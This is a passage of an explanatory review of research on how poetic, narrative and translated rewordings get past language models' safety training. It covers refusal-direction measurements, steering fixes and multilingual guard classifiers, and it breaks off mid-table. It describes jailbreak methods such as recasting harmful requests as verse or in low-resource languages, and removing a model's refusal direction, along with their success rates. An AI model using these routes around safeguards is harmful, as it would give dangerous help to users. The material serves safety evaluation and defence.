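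The tales combine an unfamiliar form with a respectable-looking task, so they exploit both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the poems exploit both weaknesses too.

Model size made little difference to the tales, which had average rates of 66.4% for small models, 72.3% for medium ones and 71.8% for large ones. Small models may resist some poems because they can't decode them. The results for tales fit this idea, since a tale that already contains the harmful material needs less decoding, but they support it only weakly because the size pattern for poems was so uneven.

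The models that refused a tale rarely pointed out what was harmful in it. Some declined the analysis in general terms, and others gave a minimal answer. The researchers take this as general caution rather than recognition of the hidden request. If they're right, the same models might refuse to help a student with a harmless dark fairy tale. Neither the poetry study nor the tales study measured how often models refuse harmless requests.

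A larger test by the same lab suggests that the problem extended to models available in 2026. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five literary and scholarly styles and sent them to 31 models. The models gave unsafe responses to 3.84% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. Averages for the five styles ranged from 37% to 65%. The rate was lowest for Anthropic's models, at 16.7%, and was around 42% for OpenAI's.

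None of the five styles is verse, so this experiment doesn't repeat the poetry study. Like the tales, the rewritten requests came with an analytical task designed to compete with the model's safety training. The results still suggest that resistance to one literary form is a poor guide to resistance to another. In 2025, OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to only 8.7% of the converted poems, though the set of models has changed since.

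News coverage has blurred the distinction between these experiments. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), first published in *The New York Times*, reports that researchers in Italy used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. That number matches the 2026 benchmark, while the poetry study covered 25 models.

The agreement between the lab's experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping sets of requests, use DeepSeek models for the automatic rewriting and share some of their judge models. Sorokoletova and colleagues belong to the same group and used the same three judges as the poetry study. The same result from another team, using its own poems, its own judges and a set of harmless verse, would be much stronger confirmation.

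### Figurative meaning in images

Image generators add another way to imply something without stating it, because a picture and its caption can together mean something that neither means alone. Suppose the library asks an image generator for a poster of the detective novel. A gardener pruning roses is harmless, and so is a sign that says "The murderer", but a poster of the gardener holding the sign gives away the ending.

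Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested nine image generators on requests for an image containing a short text, where the image and text were unsafe only in combination. They used GPT-4 to write the requests, dropped those in which either part was unsafe alone, and kept 1,400 of the most harmful that remained. They labelled the figures of speech in these requests: metaphor or simile, sarcasm, hyperbole, allusion, and the description of people as animals or of animals and things as people. The generators produced unsafe images at rates from 7.4% to 69.1%.

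OpenAI's own filters let through 76.9% of DALL·E 3's images, and 68.2% of those were unsafe. About 52% of all requests therefore produced an unsafe image that passed the filters (0.682 × 0.769).

Ability mattered here too. The models that wrote legible text in their images tended to have the highest rates, and the model with the lowest rate was bad at writing text. Harmful text in an image has no effect if nobody can read it, so improving an image generator's spelling may make it less safe even if nothing else changes.

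The exact rates are unreliable because GPT-4o judged the images, and its labels matched human ones for only 74.3% of a sample of 482. It labelled about a quarter of the safe images as unsafe. If it did so equally often for every image generator, even one that made only safe images would have a measured rate of about 24%. One generator scored 7.4%, so GPT-4o's error rate must vary between generators, which makes it risky to compare those with close scores.

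### Developers' responses

DexAI informed the companies before publishing the poetry study. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment to the press. The news service MLex contacted six developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and none responded immediately.

Google DeepMind later gave the most specific answer. Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility, said the company was "actively updating our safety filters to look past the artistic nature of content". King didn't describe the method, which could involve rewriting a figurative request in plain words before checking it. Running the 1,200 converted requests again would show whether the updated filters catch more harmful verse. Google would also need to test harmless poems to show that the filters detect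 harmful intent rather than just blocking more poems.

Anthropic has emphasised its other layers of protection. In May 2026 a spokeswoman told the journalists who wrote the Irish Times article that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is true of an output filter if the model answers in plain language rather than metaphor. It's less obviously true of a guard model that reads the same poem and may have the same weaknesses as the main model.

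## What measurements inside models show

Tests of a model's answers can show that it refuses less often when a request is translated or written as verse, but they give only indirect evidence of why. Anyone can inspect the internal workings of open models, so researchers can also measure how these models process a request before they answer.

### The refusal direction

A language model converts each token of a request into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point, and the points for requests that the model processes in similar ways lie close together.

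To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activations at one layer and one token near the end of each request. They average these over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They repeat this for many layers and positions and keep the direction that influences refusal most. A request's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

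Suppose the library's assistant represented each request with only two numbers. In English, requests for the novel's ending average (5, 5) and innocent questions average (1, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6), so a request at (x, y) scores 0.8x + 0.6y. Suppose also that the assistant refuses any request that scores above 5.

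| Language | Mean, requests for the ending | Mean, innocent questions | Difference | Scores of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 5) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 7 and 2 |
| Language A | (3, 3.5) | (1, 2) | (2, 1.5) | 4.5 and 2 |
| Language B | (−2, 6) | (1, 2) | (−3, 4) | 2 and 2 |

In language A, the difference points the same way as in English but is half as long, so the average request for the ending falls just short of a refusal. In language B, the two groups are as far apart as in English, but the difference is at a right angle to the English direction, so both groups score 2 and the English direction does not separate them. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way (English and A) and 0 when they are at right angles (English and B).

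### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested how closely real languages agree. They used Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 other languages. The resulting test set, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test requests in each of the 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe-response rate of 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. These rates count as unsafe every answer that a guard model did not classify as a refusal, so some of the 82.9% may be confused, useless text.

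The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. When Wang and colleagues removed the refusal direction of one well-protected language from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests in the other languages too, so the languages seem to share a refusal mechanism.

The models separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. All three models scored highest in English. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the ones they refused and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is shared across languages, but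 that the recognition of harm that should trigger it is often too weak.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, unsafe | Gemma 2 9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

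The scores fit this explanation well for Gemma but badly for Llama. Llama separates the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, yet it is far less safe in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tightly packed clusters in Yoruba, which raise the score. The mismatch could also arise because the silhouette score measures distance in every direction, so a language like B would score well even though none of its separation lies along the refusal direction.

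Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, testing them on Qwen2.5-14B. The unsafe-response rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. At the layer that worked best for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one (cosine about −0.01). The Bashkir direction aligned better with the English one several layers later, and the Tajik direction several layers earlier.

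Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The evidence comes from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. Still, it suggests that the parallel directions in the earlier study depended partly on its choice of languages.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues dispute that weak recognition is the main problem. They computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in 23 languages. In most of them, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in language A. On this account, the signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal.

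Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in that test were too easy. They trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, on English requests and applied it to nine other languages. When the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B ranked at least 97.7% of pairs correctly in every language. They then switched to XSTest, a test set whose harmless requests have alarming wording. In the library example, such a request might be "Which chapter kills the suspense?"

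| Language | Correct pairs, ordinary harmless requests | Correct pairs, alarming-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

The probe's accuracy in Amharic was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had almost no usable signal in that language. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. In the low-resource languages, the probe had apparently relied on superficial differences between the two sets of requests.

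Poor translation could also cause such a drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations matched about equally well, yet the probe's score fell by 21 percentage points in Telugu and only 2 in Vietnamese. But this check may miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. If the translator uses the verb for killing a person in the question about suspense, the question may seem to be about murder, even though translating it back could restore the harmless English. Balani and Panda replaced the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones, so the look-alikes may not account for the whole drop.

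*Minionese* used a different control, pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length. It trained a separate probe in each language. In three models, these probes ranked at least 85% of pairs correctly in all but the lowest-resource languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, their results in the late layers were close to chance. Outside the lowest-resource group, the harm signal was often present but below the paper's threshold for refusal.

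These results are compatible with those of Balani and Panda because the probes were trained in different languages. A probe trained in Swahili can use whatever direction separates harmful from harmless Swahili requests, while a probe trained in English can use only the English direction. In a language like B, the first probe would easily detect harm and the second would miss it. *Minionese* reports some evidence of such a mismatch. The main directions that its probes used in English and in the lowest-resource languages were almost at right angles.

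Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced how Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, gets from recognising harm to refusing. In the middle layers, the harm directions for five Indian languages pointed in nearly the same direction as the English one (average cosine 0.90), but were at least a third shorter. The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and was almost at a right angle to the harm direction. Recognising harm and refusing therefore seem to be separate steps in this model.

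The second step also varied more between languages. Sarvam-30B contains many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use tracked harm most closely in each language. Each Indian language shared five to seven of them with English in the middle layers, but at most two in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan offer one possible explanation: if English requests dominated the safety training, the experts that turn recognition into refusal in Tamil may have had little of it.

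These papers probably disagree partly because they studied different languages. A model often seems to detect harm without acting on it in languages it handles fairly well, but it detects harm poorly in the languages it handles worst. These findings are still tentative because the models studied have only 7 to 30 billion parameters. Only the companies that build the leading closed models can make the same measurements on them.

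### Local wording

Most of these tests use plain translations, which leave out the way people in a particular place would phrase a request. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili correct machine translations of harmful requests and then rewrite them in locally natural language. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction remained in each version:

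share retained = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

where r is a refusal direction and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In the library example, language A retains 50% (12.5 ÷ 25) and language B retains none.

| Language and model | Retained, corrected translation | Retained, local wording |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Llama | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Twi, Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 6.6% |
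| Hausa, Qwen2.5 | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Amharic, Mistral | 2.1% | 1.9% |

Almost every combination retained less than 10%, and local wording changed the figure by only a few points in either direction. Changing the language weakened the signal far more than changing the phrasing within it. The directions for the two versions had cosines of 0.95 or more, but this is weak evidence that the models understood the versions alike, because both directions come from subtracting the same average for harmless requests, which makes them more similar.

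The very low percentages may overstate the loss. The published figures come from layer 16 in every model, but Ivanova found that some languages agree best with English at a different layer. Native speakers also saw the models repeat themselves, copy the request or switch languages, so some of the lost signal probably comes from generally poor understanding.

### What happens when the request is a poem

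Rewriting an English request as an English poem changes the wording but not the language, so researchers can test which features of the wording matter. Sorokoletova and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to under half of their harmful poems and about a tenth of the prose originals. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed poetic devices such as alliteration, rhyme and metre from poems that had received unsafe answers, and added them to prose that the model had handled safely.

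Changing a device changed the safety label in about 16% of cases on average. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into safe ones, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 safe answers into unsafe ones. But in those seven cases, the researchers had to replace alarming words with rhyming synonyms, and they concluded that the new words caused the change.

They then tested vocabulary directly. The outcome changed consistently only when they put the explicit harmful terms from the prose back into the poems and took them out of the prose. Swapping in moderately neutral terms had no consistent effect. The library's assistant would show the same pattern if it answered a rhyme about hands that no rain can clean but refused it once the word "murderer" was added.

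With 30 texts per test, these percentages are very rough. The 5 in 30 for rhyme is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. Rewording a text in any way might also flip a few labels, so the 16% may include changes unrelated to poetry. The vocabulary finding is more convincing because the effect was consistent, though it comes from the same small sample.

The larger part of the study looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded these weights while Qwen3-14B wrote the first 50 tokens of its answers to 2,397 requests. They summarised each case in 72 attention averages, one for each combination of six kinds of token in the request (such as figurative words, harmful content and punctuation), four groups of layers and three stages of the answer.

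A probe trained on these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the answer would be safe were only 67.3% accurate for prose and 65.8% for verse. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on the balanced prose sample, and always predicting "safe" would be 53% accurate on the verse. Attention to the harmful part of the request was the most useful predictor in both forms, though a weak one.

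The probe's 98.5% accuracy may be partly due to length. The poems were much longer than the prose, and average attention per token tends to fall in longer texts because attention is spread over more tokens. The probe could use this difference to identify many of the poems without detecting anything poetic. Repeating the test with prose and verse of equal length would show how much of the accuracy depends on form.

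Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains behaviour. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. They also cite a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who found that attention is informative when the alternatives are realistic. Attention is also only one part of the computation, so a strong harm signal could exist in the activations of Qwen3-14B and barely affect the 72 averages.

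For both verse and other languages, models represent the form of a request clearly but its harm only weakly. In Sarvam-30B, a probe on the second of 19 layers identified a request's language, out of six, with 99.6% accuracy, yet the harm signal was much weaker in the five Indian languages than in English. Both sets of results suggest that models recognise harm partly by familiar wording. Responses to poems became safer when the explicit words were restored, and the English-trained probe did much worse in low-resource languages when harmful and harmless requests looked alike. Translation and metaphor both remove familiar words, although no experiment here measured the refusal direction in verse.

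### Strengthening refusal and its costs

If an assistant refuses requests that score above 5, it will answer a harmful request in language A that scores 4.5. Adding one unit of the refusal direction to the model's activations raises that score to 5.5, so the assistant refuses. But adding one unit for every request would also block an innocent question that scores 4.2, perhaps one about how detective novels hide the culprit. A larger addition would block more innocent questions.

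Wang and colleagues added the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B, which cut the unsafe-response rate to 0% in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. Ivanova's results on Qwen2.5-14B were similarly uneven. The rate fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Neither paper reports how many harmless requests the strengthened models refused.

Aziz and colleagues measured both. Their method uses a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activations, then strengthens the harm signal for requests classified as harmful and removes it for those classified as harmless. They adjusted the classifier for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and used the same examples to compare the method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer.

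| Six low-resource languages, average of three models | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% |

AdaSteer did worst on Llama 3.1, where it refused about 89% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues' method was much more selective on average, but it still raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmless requests in Sinhala from 11.6% to 25.6%.

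With this method, the models still didn't refuse about a third of harmful requests, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, 94% of these failures happened because the classifier had labelled the request harmless. In Qwen, 68% happened even though the classifier was right and the method had strengthened the signal, so a weak signal can't fully explain Qwen's failures.

Aziz and colleagues report that the method preserved the models' general ability, because scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. But the scores in the four languages they tested were only 23% to 35%, and guessing on the four-option questions would get about 25%. Scores this close to chance had little room to fall, so the test could easily have missed real damage.

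Kompella and Mahajan compared several ways to strengthen refusal in Sarvam-30B. Adding the harm direction once, while the model read the request, had no effect on the output. When they added it again at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests, so most of the effect came from the harm direction itself.

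Kompella and Mahajan also adjusted parts of the model that act late in the computation, and measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Weakening a component that works against refusal recovered 54% of the refusals, raised perplexity by 9% and blocked 1 of 35 harmless requests. Amplifying a component that promotes refusal was far more damaging. One such change more than doubled perplexity, and another multiplied it by 24 and produced no refusals. The perplexity test used English Wikipedia text, so it provides little evidence of how much the changes would degrade the model for someone writing in Tamil or Punjabi. They didn't measure perplexity for the method that recovered 65%.

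The equivalent experiment for verse is still only a proposal. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a direction that corresponds to poetic form and weakening it to see whether the model then refuses harmful poems more often.

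## How well separate safety classifiers perform across languages

A company that rents a closed model can't strengthen its refusal direction, because that requires access to the model's activations. The company can add a guard model instead, but a guard model can have the same gaps in safety performance between languages as the model it protects.

### How developers build a multilingual guard model

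Developers usually build multilingual safety classifiers by further training a multilingual language model on requests and answers labelled safe or unsafe. Few such examples exist outside English, so most multilingual training data is machine-translated. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were translations of an English safety dataset, and most of the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

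GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 labelled the English examples, and a third model decided the label where theirs differed. Kumar and colleagues then copied each label to every translation of the example. This saves a lot of work, but the label will be wrong if the translation loses the harmful meaning. To check, they had three people judge each of 50 examples per language. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the one for the English original (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed with one another much less, at 0.46, so some examples were hard to classify in any language.

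Papers on guard models mostly report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The library's strict filter caught 95 of 100 requests for the ending but also flagged 40 of 100 innocent questions, which gives it an F1 score of 81 out of 100 (190 ÷ 235). The lenient filter scores 88. A filter that blocked everything would score 67 on this test and 100 on a test with no innocent questions, so an F1 score means little unless the share of harmful items in the test is known.

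PolyGuard's main version scored 87.1 on harmful requests in its own test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. It scored 93.9 on MultiJail in English, 86.4 on the multilingual version, and 88.6 on Yoo and colleagues' mixtures of many languages. But on XSafety its score fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in the multilingual version, and the scores of most of the other classifiers that Kumar and colleagues tested also fell steeply.

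Alibaba's Qwen team trained its guard model on 1.19 million examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of the training data, and Chinese and English alone make up almost half. For most of the 119, the claim of support is based on the abilities of the underlying Qwen3 model.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. To create examples, the team split the data in half and trained a stricter and a more permissive classifier on one half. They ran both on the other half and marked the cases that the two classifiers labeled differently as controversial, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. A customer can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

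The choice between strict and loose mode can affect Qwen3Guard's scores more than the language does. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the largest version scored 92.1 in English in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Its averages for 30 less prominent languages were 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. The headline averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use whichever mode did better on each test, but a customer has to choose a mode before seeing the results.

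Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less training data for *SEALGuard*. They translated 29,604 English prompts into nine languages spoken in Southeast Asia with Google Translate, then trained a regional language model on only 5% of the resulting dataset. SEALGuard caught 97.2% of the harmful prompts in the test portion, compared with 15% for the same model before this training. Its false-alarm rate was only about 0.6%, judging by its precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful). Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of the ordinary harmful prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages.

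SEALGuard's strong results probably won't generalise. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset of everyday instructions, and all the harmful ones came from other datasets, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the style of each dataset instead of detecting harm. Balani and Panda found a similar problem when they tested probes against harmless requests that were too easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

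In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid needing training data in every language. They translated MultiJail into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, an older model pre-trained on all of them. They averaged the activations for each language and used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups. Then they picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and trained XLM-R on about 30,000 safety examples in English and their translations into the other 12. The idea is that what the classifier learns from Hindi should carry over to related languages such as Marathi.

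A classifier's training in one language seems to carry over to others, at least for translated text. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. The larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages it had not been trained on. But four of the six test sets contain only harmful items, so scores on those four don't measure false alarms. All the non-English tests were machine translations, like the training data.

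CREST did much worse on a collection of culturally specific questions, all labelled harmful. The larger version missed about 60% of them, giving it an F1 score of 56.8. Bansal and Mishra, who work for the security company Repello AI, acknowledge this weakness. They also use "high-resource" broadly, including Swahili, which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl.

| Guard model | Languages claimed | Languages in the safety training data | Languages in the main reported tests |
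|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 make up 94% of the data | About 40 for prompts, 17 for answers |
| SEALGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 27 |

### Thirteen classifiers in Singapore's languages

Developers' own results are hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 classifiers on the same dataset, RabakBench. It contains 1,341 items in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Most items began as comments on local web forums. Three language models, first checked against six people fluent in Singlish, labelled the items by majority vote.

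| F1 score | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

WildGuard, a mainly English guard model, did nearly as well as the best classifiers in Singlish but caught almost nothing in Tamil. The scores of AWS's filter dropped sharply in both Chinese and Tamil. Chua and colleagues used default settings, so this result may not apply to the better tier of AWS's filters, which covers many more languages. Qwen3Guard was the most consistent across languages of these five classifiers and had the highest average of all 13, at 82.3.

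Even that average is weaker than it looks, because 76.6% of RabakBench's items are unsafe and a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87. The classifiers can still be useful, since flagging everything would be intolerable in practice, but F1 is a poor measure of how well they would work. The comparison may also be unfair to some products. About a fifth of the items came from an automated search for mistakes by five classifiers, including AWS's filter and Llama Guard 3, which probably lowered their scores relative to the others.

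Some of the mistakes were false alarms. Singlish speakers sometimes say they will jump onto the metro track when they are merely frustrated, and most of the classifiers labelled the phrase as self-harm because they recognised the alarming words but not the local habit of exaggeration. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a later test set in seven Southeast Asian languages, also criticises RabakBench because forum comments mostly resemble conversations between people rather than requests to a chatbot. Native speakers wrote or checked every item in SEA-SafeguardBench.

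### Harmless look-alikes and hate without hateful words

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured misses and false alarms separately in eleven languages. They took two sets of statements from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, public test suites that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The look-alikes are harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, and there are between 882 and 973 per language. The implicit hate statements demean a group without a slur, swear word or explicit insult, and there are between 138 and 145 per language.

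The researchers tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. For Qwen3Guard, they counted only the label "unsafe" as a flag, which corresponds to loose mode. When they also counted "controversial," the smaller version flagged at least 78% of the look-alikes in ten of the eleven languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, look-alikes flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, implicit hate missed | PolyGuard, look-alikes flagged | PolyGuard, implicit hate missed |
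|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed only one implicitly hateful statement in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. In romanised Hindi, it flagged nearly as many harmless statements and missed 40% of the hateful ones. Hindi is one of PolyGuard's 17 languages, but its training data probably included little romanised Hindi, because most of the data came from translation software, which normally produces Hindi in its native script.

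Reporting only false alarms would be misleading here. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless look-alikes in romanised Hindi than in any other language, which would make it seem that the models serve Hindi speakers best. The word list raised no false alarms in romanised Hindi, but it also missed every hateful statement, because its Hindi entries are in the native script and matched nothing.

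A classifier's threshold affects both error rates, so Sabadin and colleagues also gave each system a ranking score, which measures how often it rates a random implicitly hateful statement as more harmful than a random harmless look-alike. Guessing would score 0.5. They compared this score with the average of individual native speakers' accuracy on the hateful and harmless groups of the same statements. The comparison favours the systems because the ranking score doesn't depend on a threshold, while each person had to give a single yes-or-no answer.

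| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The four exceptions are PolyGuard in Dutch and three guard models in French. The French native speakers had themselves labelled 55% of the look-alikes hateful, which makes the French standard easy to meet and suggests that some of the French statements have the wrong label. The English standard may be too strict, because HateCheck kept only statements whose label most annotators agreed with, but the systems also fell short in 46 of the 50 combinations in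 other languages.

Larger guard models did not help every language. Across nine languages, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. Because scores in Arabic and romanised Hindi barely moved, the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A buyer who looked only at averages would not see that performance in Arabic had barely improved.

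The toxicity classifier scored 0.64 in romanised Hindi, which is poor but better than any of the guard models. A small classifier can therefore process text in this form to some extent, and the guard models' failure probably has more to do with their training.

Sabadin and colleagues used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Under such a policy, a message that quotes hate speech might reasonably count as risky, which could explain why PolyGuard flagged so many look-alikes in all the languages. The mismatch between task and test is a less convincing explanation for the misses in Arabic and romanised Hindi, because it was the same in every language.

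The test statements are also artificial. Many are built from the same templates, and they differ from language to language, so some of the variation between languages may come from how the statements were written. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and the gaps could well be larger for languages that are.

### Form and function

Sabadin and colleagues argue that the misses and false alarms both occur because moderation systems judge a message by its form (its words and surface features) instead of its function (what the sender is doing with it). In the library, a filter that judges by form would block "Please don't tell me who the murderer is!" because it contains an alarming word, even though the message asks the assistant to keep the secret. The same filter would pass "Whose hands will no rain wash clean?", which asks who the culprit is without using such a word.

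They suggest that functions should carry over between languages better than vocabulary does. People demand money, ask for secrecy and isolate others in every language, but with different words. The same words can also serve different functions. A message that asks a child to keep a chat secret from a parent might come from a stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise party.

The word list is the clearest example of classifying text by its wording. It flagged over half of the look-alikes in English, where many of its entries matched, but almost none in Arabic, where few did. It also missed all of the implicit hate in Arabic. Many of its correct detections came from words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

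Sabadin and colleagues also point to evidence from English dialects. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. A system that judges purely by form should rank look-alikes and implicit hate badly, and the word list and the toxicity classifier did. But a system could also rank them badly because it understands too little of the language. The larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 in English and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Poor comprehension seems at least as likely to explain that drop as judging by form.

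Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that a system designed to judge messages by function would do better or treat languages more equally, because they did not test one. They explain that suitable test sets don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. They also concede that such a system would still need to understand each language, and would have to read more of people's private conversations to judge what a message is for.

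Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument. They disclose this, did not test any Tuteliq product, and have released their code and the result for every statement, so others can check the measurements. Their interest is more a reason for caution about the proposed remedy than about the error rates.

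### Why the gap between the best and worst language misleads

Unequal protection can be summarised by subtracting a filter's error rate in its best language from the rate in its worst. The measured gap will almost never be zero, even if the filter works equally well in every language.

If a filter's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and a researcher tests 100 cases per language, the measured rate in any one language will typically be off by √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the ten measured rates will differ by about three times that on average. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and got an average gap of 9.2 points.

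| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
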